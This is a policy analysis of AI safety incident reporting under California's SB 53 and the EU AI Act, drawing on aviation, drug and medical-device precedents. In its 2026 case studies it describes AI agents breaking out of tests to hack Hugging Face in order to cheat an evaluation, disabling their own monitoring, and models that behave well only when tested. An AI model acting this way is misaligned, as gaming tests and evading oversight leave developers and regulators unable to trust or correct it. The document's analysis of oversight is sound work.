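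BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence and the defence company QinetiQ had worked on a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. A safety case is a document that sets out the evidence and argument that something is safe, much as a Model Report does for an AI model. The Nimrod safety case was meant to find dangers of this kind. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that careful work would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

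The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as documentation of what they already believed. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ was supposed to check the work independently but failed to do so properly.

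In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on a different Nimrod. That warning should also have prompted another look, but nobody properly followed up the wider danger. Under the Code, a comparable incident involving a similar AI model could require a provider to update its Model Report. Such a rule would have helped the Nimrod's crew only if the people doing the update had been willing to question the original argument.

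More frequent reports would probably not have saved the Nimrod. If the same team had updated the safety case every six months with the same assumptions, each update would have added documentation without making the aircraft safer.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents that the people operating the aircraft could understand, and wanted them called "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of arguing that there was none. He investigated a single disaster, so his review can't show how often safety cases fail or how many accidents they have prevented. But AI providers could easily repeat the mistakes he describes. A provider that has released five models without a catastrophe may begin its sixth Model Report already convinced that the new model is safe.

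### Safety clutter

*Safety Clutter* (2018), by Drew Rae, David Provan and two colleagues, defines safety clutter as procedures, documents and other activities that organisations carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the actual work safer. Rae and Provan developed the idea in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019), which separates what organisations do to manage or demonstrate safety from whether people are less likely to get hurt.

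Clutter can build up in several ways. Two departments may ask for the same risk assessment on different forms. A company may extend a precaution from dangerous work to all work, or write such detailed instructions for a simple task that workers stop reading them. Safety paperwork is much easier to add than to remove, because each addition may seem reasonable and few managers want to risk an accident soon after they abolish a form.

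This pattern could easily develop in AI reporting. For instance, after a model deceived its testers, officials might ask every provider to include a page on deception in each periodic update. Two years later, providers might still be copying the same page into reports on small models that had never shown the problem. This would take them little time, but it would make it harder for readers to find the pages that had changed.

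Rae and Provan explain how useless paperwork accumulates, but they do not show how much of any industry's safety reporting is useless. People who fill in forms may also be poor judges of which ones matter. A rule that seems pointless to them may exist because of an accident before they joined.

The AI Office could look for clutter in periodic reports by recording whether each one led the provider to run a new test, change a safeguard or withdraw an earlier claim, or led officials to ask a question or take action. If 20 updates in a row to one part of the report led to none of these, officials would have a reason to examine that part. They should not drop it automatically, because a good test of a safe model will also find nothing. Giving the provider's evaluation team a version of the model with a known weakness would show whether the usual tests can find it, and if they can't, running them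 twice as often will not help.

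## What have AI safety reports revealed, and what have they missed?

Direct evidence about AI safety reporting comes mostly from 2026 and from a few American companies. The biggest test was the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI announced on 21 July, less than seven months after SB 53 took effect and 12 days before the AI Office could start enforcing the EU rules.

### Who learned about the Hugging Face incident

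OpenAI told the public that its models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It also told the AI Office and says it notified the affected organisations.

California did not require OpenAI to announce the incident, which fell outside the disclosure rules then in force, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The article adds that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

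Officials could understandably reach that view, because nobody was hurt, the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, and nobody had tampered with OpenAI's weights.

SB 53's fourth category, deception of the developer, is harder to rule out. The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A model that cheats on a test is arguably deceiving the people who set it, but OpenAI could reply that its models broke through a technical barrier without misleading anyone. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who wants to rewrite the law, says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were reportable (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026).

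California legislators deliberately narrowed the law in 2025 with amendments that limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. Loss of control was probably one of these categories, since the final text requires an injury for it to count. Developers therefore did not have to report harmless events in those categories, including one that proved to be the most instructive of the following year.

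Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and these did not trigger the Californian law either. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports incidents at Google too by the end of September. By then, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models while it reviewed cases in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites.

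The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement led its rivals to check their own logs, or to publish what they already knew. If OpenAI had only reported confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, other developers would have had to wait for the state's anonymised yearly report.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

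The emphasis on monitoring is sensible, because a developer cannot report an escape it never noticed. But OpenAI's definition is narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not an agent that leaves its test environment and moves around OpenAI's own network, or one that switches off the software that monitors it. OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator would want to hear about such behaviour before it affected anyone outside the company.

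OpenAI may have had commercial reasons too. Darren Kimura, a technology executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, pointed out that OpenAI can afford such rules more easily than some competitors. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but that was the cost of securing and monitoring models, and filling in an incident report costs far less.

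### The lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. His main claim is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

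*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says OpenAI then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

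OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing similar behaviour in future. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that he is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as a loss of control. Eighty agents opening a file they were told to leave alone would be much less alarming than 80 attacks on other companies. But officials could cope with a lower reporting threshold. If two analysts each spent half an hour on every report, as in the earlier estimate for near misses, reading all 80 would take two working weeks of one person's time.

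Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000, which is trivial for the company. The court might count violations differently, but either way the order to change its practices would matter more than the penalties.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to Boone, Bonta cites the October announcement about disabled monitoring and a research report from the following month in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Companies are cautious about what they write down because it can be used against them in this way, and lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed this example.

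Much of the case against OpenAI concerns what it allegedly did before the attack and allegedly withheld afterwards, rather than what it disclosed. A system like the aviation one described earlier might not protect OpenAI, because it does not cover pilots who break rules on purpose, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. Still, SB 53 gives developers no clear benefit for making a report that the law does not require, so a company that discovered an escape could reasonably doubt that it would gain anything by announcing it.

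### Would more reports have prevented the attack?

Constantin writes that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the July attack, and Bonta alleges that the company ignored obvious signs of trouble in the weeks before it.

Suppose the signs were visible for four weeks. The chance that a report would fall due in that time is about 31% if reports are quarterly and about 92% if they are monthly. But if the agents were breaking out for three months or more, even a quarterly report would almost certainly have fallen due while it was happening.

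California's internal-use summaries, normally quarterly, may well have given OpenAI a chance to tell the state about the breakout before 21 July. They are confidential, so the public can't check whether it did. If Bonta is right that OpenAI ignored the signs, a monthly summary would probably have left them out too. More frequent reports would have helped only if they had led someone at OpenAI to look at the logs and recognise what was happening.

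The law would have helped more if it had required a report whenever a model gained access to an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI would then have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 15 days. The report might not have come any sooner than the company's announcement, but it would not have depended on the company's goodwill. If the law had also covered escapes that stayed inside the company, the state could have learned of the earlier ones in time to prevent the attack.

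Officials would also have needed to act on the warning. SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a follow-up report, as LawAI noted. The Office could perhaps have asked OpenAI what it was doing about the escapes, or passed the report to another state agency. That might have been enough, but California would have been relying on the company to take the inquiry seriously.

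*Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that legislators don't have to choose between acting too early and acting too late. By that standard, the threshold failed its first serious test, because the state learned about a major loss of control from a company's announcement and then had to issue subpoenas to learn more. In November, the governor's recommendations to legislators included wider incident reporting, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

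### What European officials had to ask

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. The requests seem to have been a general check on compliance rather than an investigation of Hugging Face. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, takes them as a sign that the Office expects companies to have worked out whether their models carry systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include incident reporting.

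The later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were more pointed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November report by the news site Rapporteur on what the Commission wanted to know. Each question concerns something that a standing report might already have covered:

| What the Commission asked | Where the answer might already have been | Why it might be missing |
|---|---|---|
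| How many incidents happened? | Serious incident reports | Providers do not separately report near misses or events below the threshold |
| Where was the EU affected? | Serious incident reports, which describe the harm and the chain of events | The same reason; a provider may also not know everyone its model reached |
| How have the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices? | Updated Model Reports and Frameworks | A provider updates them early only if it thinks an incident undermines them |
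| Are new models becoming harder to monitor? | Model Reports, which cover developments that could change the wider risks | The provider may have learned this after its last report |

The first question, how many incidents there were, shows that the regulator does not have a reliable count. A lower threshold for incident reports would provide one. More frequent Model Reports would not, because they do not record everything that went wrong during testing.

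More frequent reporting might have answered the last question sooner, unlike the others. If a provider discovers in August that its new model's reasoning is harder to follow, and its next update is due in December, officials could wait four months to hear about it. The Code's trigger would bring the update forward only if the provider recognised that the discovery was important.

The follow-up questions suggest at least some real gaps in the standing reports, since Euronews had reported in October that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. The questions alone would not prove that the reports were bad. Officials would probably have questions after even a very good report, and an unusual incident raises issues that nobody thought to put on a form.

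Serious incident reports under the Code are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether providers have filed any. The Commission did confirm in September that OpenAI had not filed one on the RubyGems incident. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but that doesn't necessarily mean it filed a formal report, which, unlike an informal conversation, starts a schedule of further reports.

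Suppose OpenAI had treated the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach and filed its first report on 26 July, five days after the announcement. If the incident had remained unresolved, four intermediate reports would have followed, one every four weeks from 23 August to 15 November. The AI Office would have had all five reports by the time of the Commission's questions, and the later ones should have covered the root cause and what OpenAI was doing about it. If OpenAI had instead resolved the incident by early September, the final report would have been due by early November.

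The Office has also opened channels that do not depend on what a provider chooses to report. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on a model to report problems with it. These could be particularly useful for incidents like the ones at OpenAI, since an employee who had seen repeated escapes could tell the Office about them even if the company's lawyers thought they fell below the reporting threshold.

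Three European civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made a broader criticism in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They argue that the most demanding European duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about evaluation results and the computing power a model used. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions, if necessary, with its own evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market. The groups campaign for strict enforcement, but their main point fits what happened this year. If a provider misjudges an incident, more frequent declarations will repeat the misjudgement.

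### Can an outsider check a risk report?

In October 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Claims about misalignment risk are among the hardest to check, because a misaligned model might behave well whenever it detects signs of testing.

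METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review also shows the limits of public reports. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version, and they led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since they could help people evade its monitoring. The case supports giving regulators and outside reviewers more information than the public, as the Code does.

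METR could not tell whether the reassuring conclusion was sound, because it was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Readers can learn much less from a clean result if the tests often miss problems. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the provider's tests never raise false alarms. If the tests would detect such misalignment 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would detect it 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%.

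Repeating the weaker tests three months later would probably leave officials at about 7%, so improving the tests would help far more than running them more often.

There is still a reason to update a report like Anthropic's. If a model is thought safe mainly because it lacks certain abilities, that argument weakens with each more capable model. METR's review, published on 20 October, agreed about the risk as it stood in July, so a reader in December should not assume that it covers a model released since then. This supports updating reports whenever capabilities change, which the Code already requires, more than it supports publishing a particular number each year.

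Outside review also takes time. METR's verdict on Anthropic's claim came about three months after the date of the claim. If a provider issued such a report every quarter and each review took that long, reviewers would finish reviewing one report just as the next arrived, with little chance to influence it. A regulator who wants careful outside review may therefore have to accept fewer full reports, with short notices in between when something important changes.

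### A report can arrive on time without the promised content

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Any reader can easily check the accusation against OpenAI's published documents.

In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, with particular safeguards for each tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The published system cards for these three releases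 gave no tier for any of the four risks, omitting 12 ratings in total.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

OpenAI reasonably argues that it did not skip safety assessment altogether. It gave Astra the highest cyber risk rating in its Preparedness Framework, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. It had already said this in August, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. This is one of the better examples of an assessment leading a company to act. But OpenAI had only just dealt with Hugging Face, so it might have been unusually cautious about cyberattacks even without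 a written threshold.

But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control. If that is right, the reply leaves the most important part of the complaint unanswered. The Hugging Face incident had provided a concrete example of that risk several weeks before Astra's system card appeared. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. The allegation looks strong if Forlini's description of the commitments is accurate, although OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, and a court might read the framework differently.

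The three releases also show how little frequent reporting can achieve. OpenAI published three sets of safety results in about three months, more often than any periodic duty would have required, but all three lacked a loss-of-control rating. Asking OpenAI why the first one lacked this rating would have been more useful than asking for a fourth report.

Publication helped in this case because the Midas Project could compare two public documents, without a subpoena or access to OpenAI's models. An outsider could spot a missing assessment this way but could not check whether a published one was sound. METR needed confidential material to do that for Anthropic.

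### What companies reported before the law required it

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what leading companies disclosed in late 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at five American developers and found no information about one at any of them. It did find some promises to warn governments and a number of voluntary reports:

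| Developer | Promise to tell a government about dangerous models | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will notify a US government body if a model needs more than its basic "ASL-2" protections | Two reports on misuse in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information about material public safety risks it has not yet reduced | One report on misuse of its Gemini models in January 2025 |
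| OpenAI | None found | At least seven reports on malicious use from February 2024 to October 2025 |
| Meta | None found | Quarterly reports on its social platforms, but none on its frontier models |
| xAI | None found | None found; it says it aims to be open about its risk policies |

A company marked "None found" may still have had a procedure, and it may handle incidents well without a published rule about whom it will tell. OpenAI told the Institute that it had formal plans for responding to incidents, including some specific to AI safety, and that it had used its ability to withdraw a model after an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

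Meta's row shows that frequent reports aren't necessarily relevant to AI safety. The company's quarterly reports covered topics such as influence operations on its platforms, and someone could have read them all without learning anything about the dangers of Meta's most advanced AI models.

OpenAI's reports described people who used its models for hacking, political influence or other harmful purposes, and often gave the number of accounts the company had banned. They probably helped other companies and officials recognise those campaigns. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during the company's own test, with no malicious user involved. More reports on malicious users would not have revealed that danger.

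A company can fairly easily publish a report about criminals who misused its product, because it appears as the one that caught them. A report about its own models escaping is much more embarrassing, which may partly explain why voluntary reporting focused on misuse first. Companies are least likely to volunteer reports on loss of control, which is a reason to make those reports compulsory.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The Institute found it unclear how they put this into practice. If one company discovers a flaw in a common test environment, such a channel could warn the others faster than a regulator could, but outsiders cannot judge how well it works without knowing whether anyone uses it.

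None of this evidence isolates the effect of reporting frequency. OpenAI reported on misuse more often than Anthropic, but it also had far more users and started earlier, so comparing the two gives only weak evidence about whether frequent reports make models safer. The incidents of 2026 do not settle the question either, because models became more capable, new laws took effect, and companies became more willing to talk after July, all in the same period.

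California may unintentionally produce better evidence. If some developers keep sending internal-use summaries every three months while others move to every six, researchers could compare how soon each group told the state about new problems. They would have to account for developers choosing their own schedules, since a company with problems to hide might prefer the longer one. They would also need access to the summaries, or at least to the dates when each company discovered and reported each problem.

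## Can reports be merged without losing safety information?

Merging reports can remove duplicates without hiding information from anyone, as a European database of drug reactions did in 2017. But an American programme for medical devices merged reports in a way that hid millions of incidents for about twenty years.

When a patient in the EU has a suspected bad reaction to a medicine, the company that sells it must report the case. Until November 2017, companies sent many of these reports separately to national regulators, whose requirements differed. Companies now send each report only to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database, which automatically forwards a copy to the regulator in the country where the reaction happened. The database received about two million reports in 2018, 37% more than the year before, partly because companies now had to include reactions that weren't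 serious.

Before the switch, the Agency had a common electronic format and common deadlines in place, and it waited for an independent audit to confirm that the database worked. National regulators still got the cases from their own countries at about the same speed, and they could also search cases from other countries.

From the late 1990s, the FDA let some medical device manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of a separate report on each case. This saved its staff from reading thousands of near-identical accounts, but the summaries, unlike individual reports, did not go into a public database. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of the programme in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019). In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while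 nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into a hidden one. A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen less than 1% of the total. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the data, which covered about 5.7 million incidents.

The FDA could have kept the summaries and published them. Since 2018, a newer programme has done roughly that for malfunctions that cause no death or serious injury.

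These cases suggest testing any proposed merger by asking what each recipient would stop learning and how much later it would learn the rest. National drug regulators lost almost no information. The FDA lost the details of individual device failures and heard about some failures later because the reports came in batches. Surgeons and patients lost the most, because they could learn almost nothing about those failures until 2019. Officials would have missed this if they had looked only at what the FDA received.

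### One portal for several authorities

The EU may soon simplify cyberattack reporting in a way similar to what it did for drug reactions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would simplify several digital laws. It would create a single entry point, a website where a company could report an incident once and have the report forwarded to every authority entitled to it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many".

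ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the portal. The proposal covers incidents under NIS2, which protects essential services such as hospitals and power grids; the GDPR, which covers personal data; DORA, which covers banks and other financial firms; and a directive on the resilience of critical services. Rules for sectors such as energy and aviation would follow in a second stage, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Digital Omnibus Package and launches consultation*.

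A company would still have to work out which laws apply. The triggers, contents and deadlines for NIS2 reports would stay the same, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys. The company could send the information once through the portal, but would still have to prepare it in several forms.

**The portal does not cover general-purpose AI incidents.** Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification*, a blog post by the Spanish telecoms company, lists AI incident reporting as "not yet included". The official titles of the two bills, reproduced by the European Commission, show that the AI Act is amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, not the Digital Omnibus. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved the AI bill in June. The Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval later that month,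 according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The portal is still under negotiation.

In the hospital attack described earlier, the portal would help the hospital group more than the AI provider. The group would probably have to file one report under NIS2 and, if the criminals saw patients' records, another under the GDPR. It could file both through the portal, but the provider would still report to the AI Office separately.

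In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology trade group DIGITALEUROPE asks for a portal that also takes reports under the AI Act, built on an existing EU platform. That platform opened on 11 September 2026 for manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents and software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, according to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026).

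France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their objections to a single European portal in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (March 2026). Their best argument is that the portal would be a security risk. A hacker who broke into a portal holding incident reports from 27 countries would learn where many organisations are weak, and if the portal broke down during a large attack, nobody could use it to report.

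The six governments also say that reporting is part of getting help. A company under attack contacts its national response team, which knows the company and can assist while the company fills in the forms. Sending the report to an EU agency instead could weaken that relationship. Most organisations operate in only one or a few countries, so a European portal would change their routine without saving them much.

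CENTR (2026), an association of the registries that run national internet domains such as .de and .fr, makes a similar case. It points out that European companies usually report to the country where they are established, so a European portal would mainly benefit firms from outside the EU that have to report in several countries. It prefers national portals, which would also spread the risk of failure.

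The Council took up much of this in the position it agreed on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Each country would have its own entry point, and the EU would provide only an information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). This goes further than the six governments' request, which was for a European website that told companies where to report and only encouraged countries to combine their entry points. The Council also wants provisions for cross-border reports and a more harmonised framework, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

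Parliament has not agreed a position, so negotiations with the Council cannot start. In July, CENTR thought Parliament was inclined to keep the single European portal. In December, Parliament's talks on the Digital Omnibus paused after a split within its largest group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

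Some of the objections are weaker for general-purpose AI. The AI Office is already a single European recipient, and most leading providers are from outside the EU. They don't have long-standing relationships with national response teams that a central portal would disrupt. But adding the AI Act to the portal would save them little work on incidents they have to report only to the AI Office. It would help most when an incident also involves personal data or a cybersecurity breach at the provider.

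The security argument is stronger for AI because an incident notice might reveal that a provider's monitoring failed, and a Model Report could describe in detail how testers got past its safeguards. A portal could reasonably carry short notices while the longer documents went directly to the AI Office. The portal would also need a backup, such as a telephone line, in case it fails.

A portal for the three American states would remove more duplicates. In the severe version of the hospital attack, the provider owes eight filings, and one combined report to California, New York and Illinois would reduce them to six. But the combined report would have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, while California normally allows up to 15 days after discovery. California would get the report up to 12 days sooner, but the report might contain less information, and the law doesn't require the provider to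 add what it learns later. The merger would pass the test only if the provider also had to send an update by day 15.

### Reporting "only once"

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made a broader proposal on 12 October 2026, when she told a closed meeting of her political group in Sicily that the EU would introduce "Only Once". Companies would report data a single time, and AI would help officials use it efficiently. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen wants AI to cut how often EU businesses*, relays Politico's account of the speech and notes that it was the first time she had openly proposed using AI to reduce companies' paperwork.

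The Commission had already proposed a form of one-time reporting in March, as part of its plan for EU Inc., a type of company that could operate throughout the EU. Owners would file the company's details through one portal, and authorities would share them. That proposal does not mention AI. Von der Leyen did not explain how the new system would work, which companies it would cover or when it would start, so it is not yet clear whether it would affect AI safety reports.

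Merging would suit some parts of the reports better than others. A provider's address, a model's size and its release date are the same for every authority, so there is no good reason to report them twice. But a judgment that a model's risks are acceptable depends on what the model can do now and on the question the authority is asking. If officials used a judgment from January to answer a question in September, they would save the provider some work but might get the wrong answer.

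Using AI to summarise reports adds another problem. If an official asks a model to summarise a 300-page Model Report and the summary leaves out a doubt on page 212, she won't know she missed it. She could reduce the risk by keeping the originals and checking a sample of summaries against them. It would also be sensible not to use a provider's model to summarise reports about that same model.

### A common form

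A portal does little to reduce the work of writing different reports, so DIGITALEUROPE also wants one template and better-aligned deadlines. It says mismatched deadlines force companies to file updates before they have anything useful to add. CENTR agrees that a portal alone is not enough, because companies must report some incidents immediately and others within 24 hours, 72 hours or a month.

The six governments accept the need for common forms and think this work should come first. They would map every European and national duty, then align deadlines and templates, and finally agree on definitions and a common set of data. This order has a good precedent, because drug regulators also had a common format before they had a single place to send reports, but it would delay any savings for companies.

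The United States has tried for several years to harmonise its cyber incident reports, with modest results. A 2022 law set up a council of federal agencies to do this. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security reported that the council had found 45 reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. Their definitions, deadlines and forms differed. The department recommended a model deadline, form and definition of a reportable incident, and suggested studying a single reporting portal.

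The same law required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a general reporting rule for critical infrastructure. CISA published a draft in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations and give them 72 hours to report a major incident. An organisation would not have to report to CISA if it had already given substantially similar information, in a similar time, to another agency that had signed an agreement to share the reports with CISA. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, so no organisation could yet use this exception three and a half years after Congress passed the law.

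Some of the delay arose because there were twenty-two agencies, each with its own laws, computer systems and reasons for asking. AI safety reports have only a handful of recipients so far, and three of them already share a definition, so a common form should be much easier to agree on now than in ten years.

It could have a shared core and two supplements:

| Part | Contents | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
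| Core | Dates, a short description, the model involved, the harm so far, whether it involved internal use | AI Office and the three state offices |
| State supplement | Why the event counts as a critical safety incident | State offices |
| EU supplement | Chain of events and the provider's response, with the root cause in a later version | AI Office |

The provider would send the form directly to each authority, which avoids the legal obstacles to authorities sharing confidential reports across the Atlantic.

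The main danger in merging reports is that negotiators keep only the questions that every recipient already asks. For AI incidents, this would leave little more than the date and a short description, and the AI Office would stop learning the root cause. Sending every answer to every recipient would also be a mistake, because California would then hold technical details it never asked for, and that extra copy could be stolen.

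A standard form can also make an unusual event look ordinary. A model that breaks out of a test to look for the answers does not fit neatly under "cyberattack" or "equipment failure", and a hurried employee might tick whichever box seems closest. The form should have space for a plain description of the event, and analysts should read the descriptions before counting the reports in each category.

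### Accepting another law's report

Sometimes a regulator can let a report under one law count under another. SB 53 has a clause like this for incident reports. According to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack, it works in five steps:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services finds a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting. Its standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
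2. The Office may then adopt a regulation that designates the federal rule. It does not have to.
3. A developer that wants to use the federal rule declares this to the Office.
4. From then on, California treats the developer as complying with the state's incident reporting section to the extent that it follows the federal rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks Californian law.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation. The Office must revoke it if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

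Suppose Congress requires developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, California designates that rule, and a developer declares that it will follow it. The developer discovers an incident on 10 June and reports it to the department on 17 June, four days late. California's own rule would have allowed until 25 June, but because the developer chose the federal rule, missing the federal deadline also violates SB 53. A large developer could face a state penalty of up to $1 million.

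The clause can give voluntary guidance legal force. If California designated a federal guidance document and a developer declared that it would follow the document, failing to do so would violate state law, even though federal law would not require compliance.

This is a clever way to reduce paperwork, because California keeps the power to punish a company without requiring a second report. Its weakness is that the statute expressly allows the Office to designate a federal rule that does not send any reports to the state. In the example, the Commerce Department would know about the incident by 17 June, but California might never hear of it.

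If most developers switched to the federal rule, the Office's yearly report to the governor and legislature could show fewer incidents even as the real number rose, and legislators might conclude that models had become safer. The Office could prevent this by refusing to designate a federal rule until the federal government agreed to forward the reports, as the drug database does for national regulators.

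There is no hurry, because no federal incident reporting rule for frontier AI exists yet for California to designate.

### What would federal law do to the state reports?

The Trump administration wants a single, light federal law that replaces state AI laws. As CSIS recounts, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended federal legislation that would override existing and future state laws on AI.

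The main federal bills of late 2026 would probably require developers to give a new regulator whatever reports it asked for, in addition to those owed under stricter state laws, unless the states agreed to accept the federal reports. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them: Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. None has passed. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden some state laws, but the company said in October that it would rewrite that wording.

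Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, proposes a compromise in its August 2026 plan for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A developer that met a federal duty would automatically satisfy a state duty covering the same conduct, as long as the federal duty was at least as protective. States could still set stricter rules. For example, if the federal deadline for incident reports were ten days, a developer that met it would satisfy California's 15-day rule but not New York's 72-hour rule.

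ARI's approach would work automatically, whereas SB 53 leaves the decision to a state office and lets each developer choose. ARI's approach would save more paperwork, but courts might have to decide which rule is more protective. For example, a federal rule might have a shorter deadline but a higher reporting threshold, so the federal government would hear about fewer incidents sooner, and neither rule would be clearly stricter. Checking who learns what under each rule would at least show legislators which incidents the state would stop hearing about.

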